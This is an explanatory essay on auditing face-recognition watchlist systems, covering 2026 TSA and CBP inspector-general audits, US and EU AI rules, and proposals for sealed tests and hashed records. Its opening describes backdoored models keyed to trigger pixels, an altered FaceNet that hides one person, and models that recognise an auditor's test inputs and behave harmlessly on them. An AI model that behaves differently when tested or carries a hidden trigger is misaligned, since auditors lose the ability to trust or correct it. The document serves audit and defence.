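Suppose a model bases its decision on the score 3p + 50(a − b), where p is the brightness of a pixel on the trigger, and a and b are the brightnesses of neighbouring pixels in the plain background of a passport photograph. Because a and b are equal in such photographs, only p affects the decision. But a map that highlights the pixels with the steepest slopes will highlight the background, because the slope has a magnitude of 50 for each background pixel and only 3 for p. Anders and colleagues (2020) used the same principle on real networks in *Fairwashing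 Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

An auditor can test a map by covering the highlighted area and running the model again. In the toy example, painting the whole background a single grey would leave the score unchanged, while covering the trigger would change it. This check can also fail. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built models that recognised the artificial inputs used by two popular explanation methods and gave harmless answers on them. Those models worked on tables of personal data, so it is an inference that a face-recognition model could recognise an auditor's covered photographs in the same way.

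Maps would probably help least with the altered FaceNet that hides one person. A map could show which parts of the face influenced the low similarity score, but a change in the last layer would have caused that score, and no part of the picture would look suspicious.

### The 2026 audits of American airport screening

In September 2026, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published two audits of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States. TSA's checkpoint cameras compare a traveller's face with the photograph on the document the traveller presents, not with a list of suspected terrorists. TSA checks names against the watchlist before the flight. Someone on the watchlist could avoid that check by travelling on another person's document, and the camera is meant to catch the substitution.

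The first audit found that a contractor could copy passengers' driving-licence and passport images from the machines during repairs and upgrades without TSA's knowledge. According to Biometric Update's *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access*, TSA had no clear policies on this access, did not track the copying, and could not verify that the contractor had properly deleted the images. The inspector general called this a "significant weakness". The public summary does not report any misuse, name the contractor, or give the number of passengers affected.

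The audit found untracked copying but did not find tampering. A contractor who upgrades a machine can usually make some changes to its software, and an agency that does not track what is copied from the machine may also fail to track what is loaded onto it. A smuggler could also use the copied documents to find someone who looks like a customer. Both risks are inferences about what an adversary could do with such access.

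During normal operation, the machines deleted images promptly, as they should. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, had called this routine process a "nearly ideal case of data protection". The deletion also means that nobody can rerun a disputed comparison, because the live photograph no longer exists.

An agency could keep the scores and model version for every comparison but keep pictures only when the system raises an alert. In the earlier border example, that would preserve about 1,050 faces out of a million. It would also delete the pictures an auditor looking for evasion would need, those of the two or three listed people the system missed. Keeping every picture would solve this, but it would create a large store of innocent people's faces that somebody could steal or misuse. For a watchlist camera, a reasonable compromise might be to keep all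 pictures for a day or two, and after that only those from alerts and announced tests.

The second audit, published at the end of September, covered TSA's computer accounts. The inspector general found accounts with excessive privileges and others created without the required approval. ExecutiveGov's *TSA Tightens IT Access Controls After DHS OIG Audit* (2026) reports that auditors checked a sample of 362 of the 6,179 employees who left in fiscal 2024 and found that TSA did not consistently disable their accounts within three days. TSA also exceeded, on average, the 30-minute limit for people dismissed for cause. Officials blamed missed account reviews on a manual process that used spreadsheets to cover thousands of accounts on 79 systems.

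An attacker who uses a former employee's account leaves that employee's name in the change log, so weak account controls undermine the other records. The inspector general warned of possible "serious or catastrophic damage to operations and assets", according to FedScoop's *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*. However, Biometric Update's *DHS audit exposes TSA access control failures amid biometric expansion* reports that neither audit shows that the account problems affected the checkpoint machines. TSA has since corrected the permissions the auditors flagged and begun monthly reviews.

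A more alarming fault at Customs and Border Protection, which runs the border checks, let all of the agency's more than 76,000 network users use a highly privileged account to change passwords, permissions and security settings, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*. Some of the agency's systems hold biometric information. The agency removed the excess privileges after the auditors found them, and FedScoop reports no misuse.

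The first TSA audit also included covert tests with fraudulent identity documents. The tests led to three findings and six recommendations, one of which TSA rejected, but DHS has not released the details. The audit followed a request for an investigation from a group of senators in November 2024. When it began, Passenger Terminal Today reported that it would examine how far the technology helped to identify "persons of interest", but the public still doesn't know how far it does.

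### American rules for national security AI

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). It replaced both NSM-25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and the associated guidance. A framework in that guidance treated two uses of AI as high-impact, namely real-time identification by biometrics alone and classifying somebody as a known or suspected terrorist. The framework required agencies to assess the risks of such uses, test them under realistic conditions and have somebody outside the development team evaluate them.

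In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House called NSM-25 outdated and argued that it had slowed adoption and made the military dependent on single vendors. Dependence on one vendor is also a security problem for face recognition, because it leaves an auditor without a second vendor's model for comparison.

The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system that their staff depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". An agency could hardly meet this requirement without fingerprints of its model files and a log of the vendor's changes, though the memorandum mentions neither. Agencies must also test systems for integrity and reliability.

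The accountability provision forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and makes agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not require anyone outside an agency to check the agency's tests. The memorandum also does not give people a right they can enforce in court, so a traveller wrongly flagged by a system would have to rely on another law.

Much depends on the rules that follow from the memorandum. It called for a governance policy, with reporting requirements, and a classified annex by 3 September 2026, and for standard testing methods by 3 October. The agencies are to publish those methods only "where appropriate". Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* (2026) expects the provisions to become contract requirements. Those requirements would be a natural place to give the government a right to inspect training records and model files.

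A week after issuing NSPM-11, Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems. The committee sets baseline security requirements for the government's national security computers, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The committee could require signed models and protected logs across agencies, instead of leaving each agency to negotiate its own requirements.

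DHS publishes a yearly inventory of its uses of AI, which leaves out national security systems. The 2025 edition lists NEC as the vendor of Mobile Fortify, the phone app used in the Minneapolis case. Outsiders can learn from such an entry that a system exists and what it is for, which they need to know before they can request an audit. The entry doesn't include the records needed to carry one out.

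### The European exclusion and the terrorism exception

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service could therefore search its own watchlist without meeting the Act's requirements, but the Act would apply if a police force used the same software for ordinary law enforcement. Counter-terrorism often involves both kinds of organisation, so the same match could come from a system that the Act covers or from one that it exempts.

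Since February 2025, the Act has generally banned police from using live face recognition in public spaces. One exception covers a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable. Another allows police to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, including terrorism. A country must first pass a law permitting such uses. Police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it if they apply within 24 hours. They cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Border-control areas do not count as public spaces under the Act, so the ban does not cover a watchlist camera at passport control.

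The Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, including most systems that search for a face among many. Where appropriate, developers must guard against poisoned data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. Logs must record when the system was in use, which database it searched, the images that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These records would help someone challenge a false match, but they need not include the image of a suspect who evaded recognition. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

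### A proposal for security compliance

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Comiter's 2019 report for the Belfer Center, proposes "AI Security Compliance" programmes modelled on the rules that protect card payments. Compliance would be compulsory for government uses of AI, companies selling AI to the government and high-risk private uses.

Before adopting a system, an agency would weigh its value, how easily somebody could attack it, the damage an attack could do, what would be lost by not using it, and the alternatives. The agency would have to be able to justify its decision to an auditor. Agencies would apply the same test to systems already in use and take the most vulnerable ones offline until they were fixed.

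Another set of checks covers data. The agency would ask whether an adversary knew about the collection and whether the adversary controlled what was recorded. For the faces in Operation Shams II, the answer to the second question is yes, because jihadist groups chose and published the pictures. The proposal would then require the agency to validate the images further and remove suspect ones.

The Belfer Center also wants agencies to keep training data, model files and technical details secret, because having them makes attacks easier to design. But it acknowledges that secrecy has limits. If a system identifies enemy aircraft, for example, the enemy can build a similar dataset from its own aircraft and practise on that. A suspect can likewise take as many photographs of their own face as they need and test a disguise on any open recognition model.

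A bank can tell when the controls required by payment rules have failed, because card fraud eventually appears on somebody's statement. A successful evasion at a border may never come to light, so an agency running a watchlist could pass every compliance check and still miss people. Its programme would need person-by-person tests as well as paperwork. RAND has outlined several compliance models for securing frontier AI, including one in which the government authorises developers before federal agencies can use their products. That model would suit face-recognition vendors quite well, because government agencies are among their main customers.

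### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Agencies have good reasons to keep some audit findings secret. An adversary who read that a certain camera accepts a certain kind of mask would know what to buy. Publishing the model would give attackers white-box access, and suspects could learn from details of the gallery whether they were listed and which of their photographs the agency held. An agency may also need to protect the informant or foreign government that supplied a picture.

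Outside scrutiny is valuable because an agency has reasons to overlook its own failures, and its staff may not know about them. TSA, for example, did not know when its contractor was copying documents. People a system misidentifies also need an independent person to examine the evidence, since they can't see the gallery or the score. Sophia Cope and Gabrielle Ladun of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, stress the consequences for the millions of passengers who go through TSA's face checks (*DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding*, 2026).

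Secrecy can also stop an agency from fixing the problem. In a separate audit of TSA checkpoints, undercover testers tried to bring simulated weapons and explosives past the screeners. DHS classified a key finding as top secret and limited it to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. Five months after the inspector general issued the report, TSA had not formally responded. Although that audit did not cover face recognition, secrecy could similarly keep a finding about a faulty watchlist model from the people who could fix it.

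An agency can disclose that a problem exists without disclosing the method of attack. An adversary gains much more from learning which mask worked and where than from learning that, say, two of the 12 kinds of mask tested fooled the system and the agency has fixed one of the faults. The agency could publish that kind of summary promptly and release technical details after a repair. But some faults have no known repair, and in those cases even a bare count might encourage an attacker.

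Auditors with security clearances and access to the secret records can examine what the public can't. In a letter about the department hindering its work, the DHS Office of Inspector General explained that the law gives the inspector general a right of access to all DHS records, with only two exceptions. The letter and the 13-person list suggest that legal access is not enough if the department controls who may read the results. A rule could guarantee that the officials responsible for a system receive findings about it, and that the relevant committees of Congress learn of any delay.

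Sealed test sets, which work like TrojAI's hidden models, let a tester publish a score without revealing the photographs behind it. The tester also needs to limit how many times a vendor can submit, because repeated attempts can produce a better score by chance. Suppose a vendor submits 20 equally good versions, each with a true miss rate of 0.5%, for a test of 10,000 searches. Each version would miss about 50 people, give or take seven. If those variations were independent, the luckiest version would miss only about 37, and the vendor could advertise a rate of 0.37% without having improved the system.

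Before the test begins, the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the sealed set of photographs, with a long random number mixed in so that nobody can confirm a guess about its contents. A cleared auditor could later use the hash to check that the tester had not swapped photographs to favour a vendor. An agency could do the same with its gallery every night, so that it could not change the evidence without detection after a disputed arrest.

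Testing a model on a sealed set of volunteers' faces would not reveal that it had been altered to hide one real suspect. To detect that, an auditor with security clearance would have to run the photographs of everyone on the actual watchlist through the installed model, inside the agency's building. The public report could be a single line giving the number of people tested and the number of unexplained failures.
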